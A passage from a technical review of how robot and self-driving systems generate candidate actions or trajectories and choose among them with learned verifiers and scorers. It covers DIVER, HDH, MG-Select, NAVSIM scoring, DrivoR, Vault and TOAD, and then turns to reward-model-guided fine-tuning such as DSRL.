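Disagreement between candidates doesn't always mean that the choice matters. Two good routes around a cup would produce a high weight, while 32 chunks that all miss the handle in the same way would produce a low one. Park and colleagues checked this by restarting a simulator from 500 saved states and trying different candidates from each. They measured how far the best candidate's chance of success exceeded the average. This gap had a rank correlation of 0.49 with their measure of disagreement, so the weighting is informative but rough.

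They tested DIVER with π0 and π0.5, two flow-matching VLA models, on 18 tasks in RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, and on four tasks with a real Franka arm. These are the success rates with 16 candidates:

| Test | Single sample | Random pick | Verifier without weighting | DIVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, π0 | 32.2% | 33.0% | 34.9% | 38.1% |
| RoboCasa, π0.5 | 43.1% | 44.1% | 50.6% | 54.7% |
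| Franka, π0.5 | 58.3% | not tested | 65.6% | 71.9% |

The largest gain was on the real arm, at 13.6 points. That is 13 more successes in 96 attempts, which is encouraging but not conclusive. The weighting accounts for only six of those 13, and a difference that small could be luck. The RoboCasa results with π0.5 may be slightly inflated, since Park and colleagues chose the verifier's settings using that test. They kept the same settings for LIBERO-Long, a set of ten long simulated tasks, where choosing the best of 32 candidates raised success from 83.5% to 89.3% for π0 and from 93.5% to 97.5% for π0.5.

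DIVER scores candidates quickly because it reuses numbers that the policy has already calculated. In RoboCasa, scoring took 0.001 seconds with DIVER and 0.743 seconds with Robometer, more than 700 times as long. Robometer also produced a lower success rate, 50.1% against 54.7%, even though a simulator supplied it with videos of what each candidate would do. However, DIVER had trained on the same policy's attempts at the same tasks. The relative speed difference is smaller for a whole decision, because generating 16 candidates with π0.5 takes about 0.205 seconds. The total is roughly 0.21 seconds with DIVER and 0.95 with Robometer, or 4.6 times as long.

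A verifier that uses one policy's internal values as input must be retrained for another policy. Its training data must also include failures, and a good policy produces few. The training attempts for π0.5 on LIBERO-Long included 281 successes and only 19 failures.

### A small verifier with a memory

In November 2026, Hsieh and colleagues reported results for HDH, the small verifier that chooses between two chunks on a Franka arm. Like DIVER, it learns from the outcomes of the policy's own attempts, but it estimates the probability of eventual success. It also receives observations and actions from up to three previous queries, which may help it detect when the robot is repeating a failed grasp.

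On four simulated tasks, HDH succeeded in 82.3% of attempts, compared with 80.3% for a version without the history, 78.8% for a single sample and 77.5% for a random pick between the two candidates. With this policy, a random pick has the same distribution as a single sample, so the 1.3-point gap between them is due to chance. HDH's 3.5-point gain over a single sample looks modest by comparison. GPT-5 and GPT-6 did no better than HDH as verifiers, although the GPT-5 result comes from only 60 attempts. HDH added 5.4% to the typical query time.

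The real arm improved much more, from 67 successes in 150 attempts to 101, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.00012). Placing a soft toy on a plate improved most, from 64% to 94%. The policy alone sometimes closed the gripper before reaching the toy, while HDH tended to choose chunks that kept moving the gripper toward it. Success at taking a cube out of a drawer and closing the drawer rose from 38% to 52%, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). HDH needs a separate verifier for each task, so these results don't show that it would work on a new task.

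### Selection without a learned verifier

A robot can also use its policy's own probabilities to choose among candidates, most simply by taking the most probable one. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifier-Free Test-Time Sampling for Vision-Language-Action Models* that fine-tuned policies often put nearly all their probability on one answer, so the candidates hardly differ. Their method, MG-Select, instead measures how much the policy relied on its input.

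For each action token, the policy calculates one distribution, P, with all its input and another, Q, with the instruction, the joint positions or both hidden. The score is the sum of KL(Q‖P), usually over only the first five tokens, which describe the overall movement before the fine detail. A high score means that hiding the information strongly changed the prediction, which Jang and colleagues treat as a sign of confidence. In RoboCasa, summing over the first five tokens gave 48.1% success, compared with 44.5% for all the tokens.

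The method needs no failed attempts, no preference labels and no second model. In one simulated comparison, it achieved 50.3% success, compared with 50.7% for RoboMonkey's verifier, and took 0.88 seconds per decision instead of 1.19. It works better if some inputs are hidden from the policy during fine-tuning, so the best version involves some retraining. In RoboCasa, this training alone raised success from 40.2% to 42.7%, and adding selection raised it to 48.1%.

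But a confident policy can still be wrong. If it takes "middle drawer" to mean the upper one, it may rely heavily on the instruction and still act on the wrong object. The benefit also varies between policies. When Park and colleagues adapted MG-Select to flow-matching models, it raised π0.5's success rate in RoboCasa from 43.1% to 51.3% but lowered π0's from 32.2% to 28.6%. Jang and colleagues found a small loss on some simple tasks, where the policy's usual action was already nearly ideal and sampling only added small errors.

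### How to tell whether selection helps

Engineers can start by checking whether the candidates differ. If they don't, a different way of sampling might help, but a better verifier won't. PlanDiv gives each candidate a different plan. With eight candidates on CALVIN, this removed 30% of the failures seen with a single candidate, while ordinary resampling removed at most 21%. *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (2026) rephrases the instruction for each candidate, which brought the candidates closer to the demonstrated action than repeated sampling did.

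Varied candidates create a new risk if the software averages them. If some pass to the left of a cup and others to the right, the average may hit it. *Verify, Act, Distill* (2026) tests a weighted average of eight candidates as an alternative to executing the best one.

The next check is how good the best available candidate is. In a simulator, engineers can restart from the same state, try every candidate and see which ones succeed. The share of the possible gain that a verifier achieves is then

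(success with the verifier − success with a random pick) / (success with the best candidate − success with a random pick).

PlanDiv reports 76% for one candidate and 86% for the best of eight, so a verifier that reached 81% would achieve half the possible gain. If the best candidate is rarely good enough, the policy or the sampling needs improvement, but if it is usually good enough and the robot still fails, the problem is the verifier.

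Distance to a demonstration is a poor substitute for this test. Kwok and colleagues found that when a perfect judge picks the action closest to the demonstration from more than 100 random ones, that action beats OpenVLA's usual output. A large enough random set will almost always contain an action close to the target, but a robot has no perfect judge to find it.

Testing several values of N, the number of candidates, can reveal a verifier whose choices get worse as candidates are added. As N grows, the top score is more likely to belong to an action that the verifier overrates. Kwok and colleagues saw this with V-GPS, an earlier verifier, whose chosen actions moved further from the demonstrated ones once it had more than eight candidates. RoboMonkey kept improving up to 64 candidates, but the test favoured it because its training labels were based on the same distance from demonstrated actions.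 Often the gains level off instead. VeriSpace raised OpenVLA's success rate from 37.0% to 55.0% with eight candidates, and 32 candidates added only one more percentage point.

Latency should be measured on the hardware the robot will use and include both sampling and scoring. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, a single OpenVLA action took 0.21 seconds. Sampling and checking eight actions took 0.62 seconds on one graphics processor and 0.28 seconds on eight processors. Simulators often pause until an action is chosen, so a slow verifier can look better in simulation than on a moving arm.

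Finally, a random pick from the same candidates separates the verifier's contribution from everything else that changed. The usual baseline for a token policy is its most probable action, and sampling can change the success rate before any verifier is involved. None of these real-robot tests included a random pick:

| Method | Attempts per version | Policy alone | With selection |
|---|---|---|---|
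| RoboMonkey | 40 | 35.0% | 60.0% |
| RoVer | 70 | 72.9% | 88.6% |
| VeriSpace | 300 | 58.3% | 72.3% |
| DIVER | 96 | 58.3% | 71.9% |
| HDH | 150 | 44.7% | 67.3% |
| MG-Select, familiar tasks | 96 | 37.5% | 47.9% |
| MG-Select, new tasks | 32 | 53.1% | 71.9% |

The omission matters little for DIVER and HDH, because picking randomly from their candidates is equivalent to running the policy once. It matters more for RoboMonkey, whose Gaussian sampling and majority vote could help by themselves, and for RoVer, which adds candidates that the policy never proposed. On MG-Select's familiar tasks, the version with selection also received the extra training with hidden inputs, so the 10.4-point gain reflects both training and selection.

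## Scoring and searching trajectories for a car

Many driving planners also generate candidate trajectories and pick the one with the highest score, but their scorers usually learn from a formula instead of from successes and failures. The formula requires a detailed map and the exact positions of nearby road users over the next few seconds. Recorded drives include this information, but a car on the road has only its sensors. Engineers therefore apply the formula to candidates in recorded scenes and train a network to predict the resulting scores from the sensor data.

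This kind of planner can pick a bad trajectory because the network mispredicts the formula's value, or because the formula itself scores bad driving highly.

### The NAVSIM formula

Most of the planners below learn the formula from *NAVSIM* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark. A planner receives the current sensor data, with the option of using frames from the previous 1.5 seconds, and outputs a single four-second trajectory. A simulator then moves a car along it using a tracking controller and the bicycle model, while other road users repeat their recorded movements. From the result it calculates the PDM score, which takes its name from the Predictive Driver Model, a rule-based planner that chose its own trajectories this way:

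PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 5 × EP + 2 × C) / 12.

Each sub-score is between 0 and 1:

- NC (no at-fault collision) is 0 if the car hits another road user and the collision counts as its fault. Hitting a static object gives 0.5.
- DAC (drivable area compliance) is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area.
- TTC (time to collision) is 0 if the car ever comes too close to a collision, assuming that it keeps its current speed and heading.
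- EP (ego progress) is the distance travelled along the route, divided by an estimate of how far a car could safely have gone. The estimate comes from PDM-Closed, a version of the rule-based planner.
- C (comfort) depends on whether acceleration and jerk stay within fixed limits.

The whole score is zero if the car collides with another road user or leaves the road. The other three sub-scores can compensate for one another. Suppose plans A and B are both safe. A is comfortable but makes only 60% of the possible progress, so it scores (5 + 3 + 2)/12 = 0.833. B makes full progress but brakes too hard, so it scores (5 + 5 + 0)/12 = 0.833. The two plans get the same score, although many passengers would prefer one over the other.

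A learned scorer's errors would break this tie. If it predicts 0.62 instead of 0.60 for A's progress, A's total rises to 0.842 and A wins. If it gives B a 10% chance of being comfortable, B's total rises to 0.850 and B wins. Errors about collisions matter more because NC multiplies everything else. Lowering a plan's predicted NC from 1 to 0.98 reduces its total by 0.017, as much as losing 4% of the possible progress.

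*NAVSIM* reports that the top three entries in its 2024 competition kept their places when all three weights were equal. This is some evidence that rankings of planners, which average over many scenes, don't depend much on the weights. But changing the weights can still change a single choice. With equal weights, A beats B by 0.867 to 0.667.

The formula also has no term for traffic lights or stop signs. It doesn't count being hit from behind as the car's fault, so a plan that stops abruptly and gets rear-ended loses no points for the collision.

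### DrivoR: separate networks for planning and scoring

Kirby, Boulch and colleagues (2026), in *Driving on Registers*, describe a planner called DrivoR that works in four steps:

1. An image network compresses the view from each of four cameras into 16 lists of numbers.
2. One decoder uses these lists, together with the car's own motion and a navigation command, to generate 64 candidate trajectories.
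3. A second decoder receives the coordinates of each candidate and the compressed images. It predicts the five NAVSIM sub-scores and a sixth for driving in the correct direction.
4. Software combines the sub-scores and selects the candidate with the highest total.

During training, only the candidate closest to the human driver's trajectory moves towards it, so the others can represent different manoeuvres. The scorer learns to predict the formula's value for each candidate, using a separate cross-entropy loss for each sub-score.

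Kirby and colleagues stop the scorer's training signal from reaching the decoder that generates trajectories. This separation made a large difference on their validation scenes. A single decoder for both jobs scored 84.7 out of 100, two decoders without the signal blocked scored 86.8, and two with it blocked scored 90.0. Predicting only the total score instead of its parts lowered the result to 88.2, probably because a network can learn whether the car left the road more easily than it can learn a product of several such answers.

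The scorer can learn only what the formula contains. In one example from Kirby and colleagues, a traffic light is visible ahead, but the scorer's attention is mainly on the rear camera. They suggest that adding a traffic light sub-score to the formula might correct this. DrivoR still obeyed traffic lights in nearly every test scene, perhaps because its candidate trajectories resemble human driving.

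### Changing driving style through the weights

Because DrivoR predicts each sub-score separately, engineers can change how it drives without retraining it. Kirby and colleagues used the standard weights for the original NAVSIM benchmark and more cautious ones for NAVSIM v2, a harder version that also starts the car from unusual positions:

| Sub-score | Standard weight | Cautious weight |
|---|---|---|
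| No at-fault collision (exponent) | 1 | 10 |
| Drivable area (exponent) | 1 | 13 |
| Driving direction (exponent) | 0 | 6 |
| Time to collision | 5 | 14 |
| Progress | 5 | 15 |
| Comfort | 2 | 2 |

The first three weights are exponents. Suppose a fast plan has a predicted NC of 0.97 and full progress, while a slower one has an NC of 0.99 and 80% progress, and all their other sub-scores are 1. With the standard weights, the fast plan scores higher, 0.97 to 0.91. With the cautious weights, the fast plan's collision term drops to 0.97¹⁰ = 0.74, and the slower plan scores higher, 0.82 to 0.74.

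An exponent has no effect on a sub-score of exactly 0 or 1. It changes which plan is chosen only because the scorer outputs fractions when it is uncertain, so the cautious weights mainly penalise uncertainty about collisions and road edges. This works well if the fractions are accurate, but if the scorer gives 0.97 to safe plans, the car will drive slowly for no reason.

The cautious version did better on safety and comfort and made less progress, as intended. Kirby and colleagues tuned its weights on only seven scenes, some of which are also in the final test. The benchmark's organisers allowed this, but the results are weak evidence that the same weights would suit other roads.

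### Vault: more progress than the human driver

The human drivers in the NAVSIM recordings score an average of 94.8 out of 100. They lose almost all of the remaining points on progress, where they average 87.5. A planner can therefore make up for points lost to other faults by driving further than a person would.

*VAULT* (Xing, Ke and colleagues, 2026) makes use of this by collecting, during training, trajectories that the planner generated and the formula gave a perfect score. The planner then learns to imitate these along with the human's trajectory. At run time, the planner generates 1,024 candidates, and a scorer similar to DrivoR's picks one.

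Vault's score of 94.6 is close to the human average, but the sub-scores are quite different. Vault averages 92.9 for progress, 99.0 for comfort and 99.0 for avoiding at-fault collisions, which means that it caused a collision in at least 1% of these four-second scenes. The human drivers caused none. (The comparison is a little unfair, because the benchmark leaves out scenes in which the human's own trajectory scored below 80.)

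In two example scenes, Vault overtakes the car in front on the right, while the human driver stayed behind it. The formula gives a higher score for the extra distance. But the other car only repeats its recorded movement, so the test can't show whether its driver would have braked or swerved.

Xing and colleagues also used the formula itself to choose among the 1,024 candidates. This raised the score to 99.3, and choosing among only 64 candidates still gave 98.4. A very good candidate was nearly always available, so Vault lost most of its points because the scorer did not pick it.

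### Learning from human takeovers

A person supervising a car can take the wheel for any reason, including faults that the designers of a scoring formula left out. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a scorer on such takeovers in *Improving While Deployed*. They used 11,162 takeovers from production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai, with each recording covering the 30 seconds before and after the driver intervened.

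The driving model plans six seconds ahead. If the driver takes over within those six seconds, the full six-second path that the car actually followed counts as a negative example. This path begins with automated driving and ends with the driver's correction. Ren and colleagues include the correction because it often comes too late. If a pedestrian steps into the road, for example, a good plan would start braking before the driver has to.

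The scorer compares the recorded path with three kinds of alternative: the model's own 32 plans, randomly stretched or shortened versions of those plans, and the driver's correction shifted 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier. Its loss has two parts:

L = L_match + L_preference.

The first part raises the score of the alternative k that is closest to the recorded path:

L_match = −λ ln( exp sₖ / Σᵢ exp sᵢ ).

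Here sᵢ is the score of alternative i. The weight λ is 1 for ordinary driving and for driving after a takeover, but 0.1 for negative examples, because the recorded path is a poor guide in those cases.

The second part applies only to negative examples:

L_preference = ln(1 + exp(s_rec − s_alt)).

Here s_rec is the recorded path's score, and s_alt is the logarithm of the average of exp sᵢ over the alternatives. If the recorded path scores 1 and s_alt is 0, the loss is 1.31. Lowering the recorded path's score to −1 reduces the loss to 0.31. This is the Bradley-Terry loss for a comparison in which the alternatives, as a group, are preferred to the recorded path. The loss doesn't label any single alternative as good, which is sensible because the car never drove them.

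Ren and colleagues use the scorer to correct training data from the six seconds before each takeover, rather than running it in the car. If the best alternative scores more than 0.1 higher than the recorded path, the driving model learns to imitate the alternative instead. This replaced about 34% of the recorded paths in those periods.

They tested the result on 587 simulated scenes, which they reconstructed from takeovers that weren't in the training data:

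| Driving model | Scenes passed |
|---|---|
| Before the takeover data | 70.9% |
| Imitating the recorded paths | 75.3% |
| Imitating the corrected paths | 81.6% |

The preference loss accounts for much of the gain over plain imitation. Without it, the success rate in a similar test was 77.2%, compared with 81.4% for the full method. Small changes in the set of alternatives also had large effects. Shifting the driver's correction by three amounts instead of five lowered success to 75.9%, and making five random versions of each plan instead of three lowered it to 78.6%. The published settings were the best of those tested on these scenes, so the gain may be partly due to chance.

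A takeover is an imperfect label. Drivers sometimes intervene when the car's plan was reasonable. About 36% of these takeovers involved navigation, such as a missed turn, so the car's motion may have been safe. The six-second window can also penalise good driving that happened just before a pedestrian appeared. The method treats driving without a takeover as good, so a near miss that the driver didn't notice would become a positive example.

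### TOAD: searching for a higher score

A scorer can also guide a search for trajectories that the planner never proposed. Xu, Zablocki and colleagues do this with TOAD, which leaves both the planner and the scorer unchanged. TOAD describes each trajectory by its controls, u, an acceleration and a yaw rate for each of eight half-second steps. The bicycle model converts these 16 numbers into a path for the scorer.

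TOAD uses the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly samples possibilities and concentrates on the best ones:

1. It starts from the planner's chosen trajectory and sets a spread for each of the 16 numbers.
2. It draws 64 random sets of controls from a Gaussian distribution with that centre and spread.
3. It scores the resulting trajectories and keeps the best eight.
4. It moves the centre to the average of those eight, and sets the new spread to their standard deviation.
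5. It repeats steps 2 to 4, usually five times in all. It then compares the final average with the planner's original trajectory and returns whichever scores higher.

One of the 16 numbers, for example, is the braking in the first half second. The planner brakes at 1 m/s², and the search tries 0.6, 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8. If 1.4 and 1.8 score best, the next round centres on 1.6 with a smaller spread.

The search maximises

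J(u) = S(u) − λₐ‖u − u₀‖² − λ_c C(u),

where S is the learned score, u₀ contains the planner's original controls, and C measures how far the motion exceeds fixed limits on acceleration, jerk and turning. The comfort term is exact because software can calculate it directly from the controls.

The middle term, the anchor, penalises distance from the planner's trajectory. Its weight λₐ is 0.5, so changing one acceleration by 0.2 m/s² adds a penalty of 0.02, while changing it by 1 m/s² adds a penalty of 0.5. A large change is worthwhile only if it raises the score a lot.

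The anchor keeps the search within what Xu and colleagues call a trust region, the area around the planner's proposals where they expect the scorer to be reliable. The initial spread of the search also helps keep it there. This spread is half that of the planner's candidates, with a small minimum, so the search explores more when the candidates differ more.

Removing the anchor lowered DrivoR's result by 4.5 points on the small set of tuning scenes. Results for another planner, iPad, peaked after five rounds and then declined, even though each round searched for trajectories with higher learned scores. This is overoptimisation within a single decision, before anyone has trained a policy against the score.

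### When search makes the driving worse

TOAD raised DrivoR's score on NAVSIM v2 from 54.6 to 56.3. Xu and colleagues then replaced DrivoR's scorer with those of two other planners, GTRS-A and SparseDriveV2. The same search now did serious damage:

| Scorer | Choosing among DrivoR's candidates | Searching | Searching with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR's own | 54.6 | 56.3 | not reported |
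| SparseDriveV2 | 39.0 | 40.1 | 54.8 |
| GTRS-A | 38.2 | 24.7 | 54.2 |

The other two scorers had learned only from a fixed vocabulary, a long list of trajectories that engineers calculate in advance. DrivoR's scorer learned from the trajectories its planner generated, which changed throughout training. Xu and colleagues think this is why it remains accurate during a search.

Results with Hydra-MDP, a planner that shares GTRS-A's vocabulary, support this explanation. When the GTRS-A scorer ranked Hydra-MDP's candidates, the score fell only slightly, from 40.9 to 40.3. Searching with the same scorer lowered it to 38.1. Still, the comparison includes only three scorers, and they differ in other ways. This version of DrivoR had trained on 134,000 extra synthetic examples, which may have made its scorer more reliable on unusual trajectories.

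Much of DrivoR's drop in score occurred without a search, because using the GTRS-A scorer to choose among DrivoR's existing candidates lowered the score from 54.6 to 38.2. A scorer that works well in its own planner can therefore rank another planner's trajectories poorly, and the usual test of ranking its own vocabulary wouldn't reveal this.

One safeguard stops the search early if the scorer's confidence in the best trajectories falls below 80% of its initial level. The other lets the car use the new trajectory only if the planner's own scorer also rates it above the original. With both in place, the GTRS-A search's score recovered from 24.7 to 54.2, still slightly below DrivoR without any search. The safeguards therefore removed most of the harm from using a bad scorer, but searching with it still brought no benefit. They also depend on having a better scorer available, and would miss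 an error that both scorers make.

Even with a good scorer, the search made many individual plans worse. The trajectory TOAD returns never has a lower learned score, after allowing for comfort, than the one it started from. But when Xu and colleagues applied the benchmark's formula to results for DrivoR, Hydra-MDP and iPad, TOAD had lowered the score in 18% to 28% of scenes on the original NAVSIM and 21% to 35% on NAVSIM v2. Most of these were small losses of progress. The score fell by more than 10 points in 2% to 4% of scenes on the original NAVSIM and 5% to 17% on NAVSIM v2. The serious cases included leaving the road in narrow corridors and driving too close to other traffic.

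TOAD gives weaker planners DrivoR's scorer as well as a search, so their average gains don't measure the effect of the search alone. iPad improved from 34.7 to 49.8, but using DrivoR's scorer to choose among iPad's original candidates raised the result to 45.6, so most of the gain came from the better scorer. For Hydra-MDP, the new scorer alone lowered the result to 37.3, and adding the search raised it to 49.7.

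On the original NAVSIM, search added only 0.1 points to DrivoR's 94.6. Xu and colleagues argue that the set of candidates often limits a planner more than the scorer does. Vault's results suggest that the scorer is the greater limit on this benchmark, since a perfect choice among Vault's candidates would have raised the score by almost five points.

### What open-loop and closed-loop tests can show

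In an open-loop test, the planner never has to deal with the consequences of its plan. In a closed-loop test, its first movements change what it sees next, and it has to plan again from there. The tests in this section differ in other ways too:

| Test | Images | After the first plan | Other traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM v1 | Real | The car follows the plan for 4 seconds | Repeats its recorded movement |
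| NAVSIM v2 | Real, then synthetic | The planner plans again from nearby positions prepared in advance | Vehicles react by a simple rule, pedestrians don't react |
| Takeover scenes | Synthetic | The planner keeps planning from wherever the car goes | Repeats its recorded movement |
| HUGSIM | Synthetic | The planner keeps planning from wherever the car goes | Vehicles react |
| Bench2Drive | CARLA's graphics | The planner keeps planning from wherever the car goes | Reacts |

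*Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, classes the original NAVSIM as open-loop, even though it simulates the car's motion. The test can show whether a plan made from real camera images would avoid the recorded traffic for four seconds, but not whether the car would recover after drifting half a metre towards the kerb.

NAVSIM v2 tests this kind of recovery. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) first scores a plan made from the real images. It then shows the planner synthetic images from positions around where the human driver was four seconds later, including up to 2 metres to either side. The planner makes a new plan from each position, and the positions closest to the end of its first plan count most. The final score is the product of the two stage scores, so 0.9 and 0.6 give 0.54.

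This is called pseudo-closed-loop testing because the planner must plan from displaced positions, but those positions come from a fixed set. The displaced positions seem to be harder for planners than the synthetic images. One older planner scored 62.3 on real images and 61.0 on synthetic versions of the same views, but only 44.2 from the displaced positions.

Some papers apply NAVSIM v2's formula without the second stage, a practice Cao and colleagues discourage. Vault's score of 91.2 comes from such a test, so it isn't comparable with the 56.3 for DrivoR and TOAD.

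Across 83 planners, the two-stage score had a correlation of 0.89 with results in a closed-loop simulator, compared with 0.83 for a single stage. It needs about 13 plans per scene instead of 80, which makes it a good way to compare many planners with less computation. However, the correlation is between two simulations, and Cao and colleagues say they do not claim a correlation with driving on real roads.

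*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results on the original NAVSIM with those on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.90, but it was calculated from only eight planners, so the true value could be much lower. One planner, SafeDrive, ranked third on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive. It had the best collision sub-score of the eight, and Wang and colleagues attribute its lower rank on Bench2Drive to that benchmark's penalties for driving too slowly.

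Progress predicted the Bench2Drive results much better than the collision sub-score did, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.45. But all eight planners had collision sub-scores between 97.8 and 99.5, which leaves little variation to correlate, and Bench2Drive's score depends heavily on completing the route. The lower correlation therefore doesn't show that avoiding collisions is unimportant.

Closed-loop tests can reveal failures that don't show up in four-second plans. HUGSIM reconstructs real streets as three-dimensional scenes, and the other vehicles in them react to the car, according to *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026). DrivoR's scores on the original NAVSIM are within two points of the human average, but on HUGSIM it completed only 49.8% of its route on average. It had never trained on HUGSIM's scenes, so unfamiliar images and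 cameras may explain some of the gap.

TOAD had mixed results in the HUGSIM simulator, whose driving score combines route completion with safety and comfort. On scenes from nuScenes, one of the simulator's four source datasets, TOAD raised DrivoR's score from 39.7 to 49.9. On Waymo's scenes, it lowered the score from 44.2 to 42.8 because the car drove more cautiously and completed less of its route.

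Closed-loop results also depend on the simulator's accuracy. Kirby and colleagues found that HUGSIM's official code passed the wrong heading to the car's controller and used inconsistent comfort limits. They corrected these errors and recalculated every planner's score. In the takeover scenes, the surrounding traffic doesn't react to the car, so a car that pulls out too early may fail the test when a real driver would have let it in, or pass when a real driver would have sped up.

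Rare failures are even harder to measure in simulation. If a planner passed all 587 takeover scenes, its true failure rate on similar scenes could still plausibly be as high as 0.5%. A much larger test would reduce this uncertainty, but only for the kinds of events its designers had recorded or thought to simulate.

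## Training the robot's policy to raise the score

Fine-tuning uses the score during training, so the machine no longer has to generate and score candidates every time it moves. But fine-tuning has no built-in limit on how far it can change the policy's behaviour, so most methods also keep the new policy close to the original.

### The objective and its penalty

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, give the usual objective:

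J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ] − β E[ KL( π(·|o) ‖ π_ref(·|o) ) ].

The first term is the usual expected total reward under the new policy π, where each reward rₜ can come from a reward model or a person. In the second term, π_ref is the original policy, or whatever policy collected the training data. The KL divergence between the two policies is averaged over the observations o that the robot encounters under the new policy, and β sets how heavily it is penalized. With β = 0.5, each nat of divergence lowers the objective by as much as losing 0.5 of reward.

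The best policy under this objective has a simple form:

π(a|o) ∝ π_ref(a|o) exp( A(o, a) / β ).

Here A is the advantage, meaning how much more total reward action a leads to than the original policy's average from the same point. Suppose a robot reaches for a drawer handle from the side 80% of the time and from above 20% of the time, with advantages of −0.2 and 0.8. The penalty then determines how far training moves it:

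| β | From the side | From above | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 23% | less than 0.01 |
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 0.11 |
| 0.25 | 7% | 93% | 1.27 |

An action that the original policy never takes keeps a probability of zero, however good it is. The effect of an error in the score grows exponentially with 1/β. If a reward model overrates pulling the wrong drawer by 0.5, the error multiplies that action's weight by 1.65 at β = 1 and by 7.4 at β = 0.25.

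This formula is hard to apply directly to a flow-matching policy, because the probability of an action under such a policy is difficult to compute. Engineers therefore often use other methods to keep the robot close to its original behaviour.

### Online learning and DSRL

In online reinforcement learning, the robot attempts a task, receives a reward, updates its policy and tries again. The training data includes the policy's own mistakes, which demonstrations rarely contain. But every attempt takes time on the robot, somebody has to reset the scene, and an exploratory movement can break something.

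Learning a new policy this way is usually too slow for a real robot. In *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning*, Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues (2025) tried it on a Franka arm that had to put a cube in a bowl. They used RLPD, an established method that adds demonstrations to the robot's own experience. After about 40 attempts, the arm succeeded in none of 10 tests, even when a person had stepped in to correct it during training. A diffusion policy that copied the same 10 demonstrations succeeded twice.

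Their own method, DSRL, starts from such a policy and leaves its weights unchanged. Given the same observation and the same starting noise, the policy always outputs the same action, so choosing the noise is a way of choosing the action:

1. A small network receives the robot's observation and picks the noise, which would normally be random.
2. The frozen policy turns this noise into an action or action chunk, and the arm executes it.
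3. The software stores the observation, the noise, the reward and the next observation.
4. A second network, the critic, learns to predict the total future reward for each choice of noise. The first network learns to pick noise that the critic rates highly.

This avoids sending training signals back through every step that turns noise into an action, which is slow and numerically unstable. It also works without access to the policy's weights, for instance when a company offers the policy only through an online interface.

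After about 40 attempts with DSRL, the arm put the cube in the bowl 9 times out of 10. Wagenmaker and colleagues then steered π0, which has 3.3 billion parameters. Its success at turning on a toaster rose from 5 in 20 to 18 in 20 after 80 attempts. Its success at putting a spoon on a plate rose from 15 in 20 to 19 in 20 after 65 attempts, a difference that could easily be luck.

DSRL has no explicit KL penalty. Because the policy is frozen, the robot stays near motions the policy has learned, as long as the noise stays in its usual range. Liang and colleagues, for example, limited each noise value to between −2 and 2 in one experiment, which covers about 95% of the values a random draw would give. Limiting the noise restricts which motions the robot can make, but not how often it makes each one. A motion that the original policy makes once in 100 attempts can become the robot's usual choice.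 DSRL also can't help if no choice of noise produces a motion that works.

A second version of DSRL uses the fact that many noise values lead to nearly the same motion. One critic learns the value of motions, and a second critic learns from the first the value of each noise choice, including choices the robot has never tried. On a simulated task, this halved the number of samples needed. It also lets DSRL learn from old recordings, which contain actions but no noise values. *OGPO* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning all of a policy's weights, tests another variant called DSRL+. This variant adds best-of-N selection, in which the critic chooses among several outputs of the steering network before the robot moves.

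### Replacing human rewards with a reward model

In the original DSRL experiments, the real robots got a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. Lee and colleagues note that people labelled the attempts by hand. Two teams have since replaced those labels with scores from a reward model.

Liang and colleagues used Robometer to steer π0 on a Franka arm. The robot had to put a bowl on a cluttered table after taking it out of a tall dish rack, which blocked the gripper if it approached too low. Before training, π0 succeeded 20% of the time. After at most 45 minutes of training, or 10,000 control steps, it succeeded 85% of the time with Robometer's rewards and 55% with RoboReward-4B's. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the difference between the two reward models is 17 successes against 11, which could be chance (p = 0.08).

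The evidence was stronger in a two-stage task, where the robot had to put corn in a pot and then put the lid on. Success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer but stayed at 20% with RoboReward-4B (p = 0.004).

False positives explain much of this gap. During training, RoboReward-4B correctly identified 6 successes but also labelled 45 failures as successes, often because the arm had moved the wrong object. Robometer identified 18 successes and had no false positives. Here a false positive also ended the attempt before the robot could try the right motion. In the two-stage task, RoboReward-4B often gave the full score when the corn had landed beside the pot, and the software then moved on to the lid.

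Robometer's clean record comes from a small number of attempts, and Luo and colleagues did find wrong-object errors with it in simulation.

The reward model also determined when each attempt ended. With Robometer, an attempt to move the bowl ended as a success if the predicted probability of success passed 0.6, or as a failure after 240 steps. A person still had to put the objects back after each attempt, so 10,000 steps required at least 41 resets.

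Lee and colleagues compared two reward models with a person on a smaller WidowX arm. They ran DSRL for 6,000 steps, with attempts of up to 70 steps and a reward only at the end. These are the success rates over 20 trials:

| Source of the reward | Toy monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy, no further training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward-8B | 50% | 80% |
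| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

RoboReward-8B clearly worked better than Gemini on the toy monkey, with 10 successes to Gemini's 2. The person's scores led to 15 successes, but the gap between the person and RoboReward-8B is less certain. The person gave only 0 or 1, while the two models gave scores from 1 to 5, so accurate two-value scores were at least as useful as less accurate five-value scores.

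### Sparse and dense rewards

A sparse reward arrives only when the task ends, while a dense reward arrives at every step. Dense rewards can speed up learning by giving the robot credit for progress. Liang and colleagues trained new policies to close a drawer and a microwave in simulation. With rewards from a version of Robometer trained only on other simulated tasks, the policies needed a quarter to a half as many samples as with the simulator's true success signal, which is a sparse reward. They chose tasks that policies eventually learned to do almost perfectly with the sparse reward, so the experiment measured learning speed rather than final performance.

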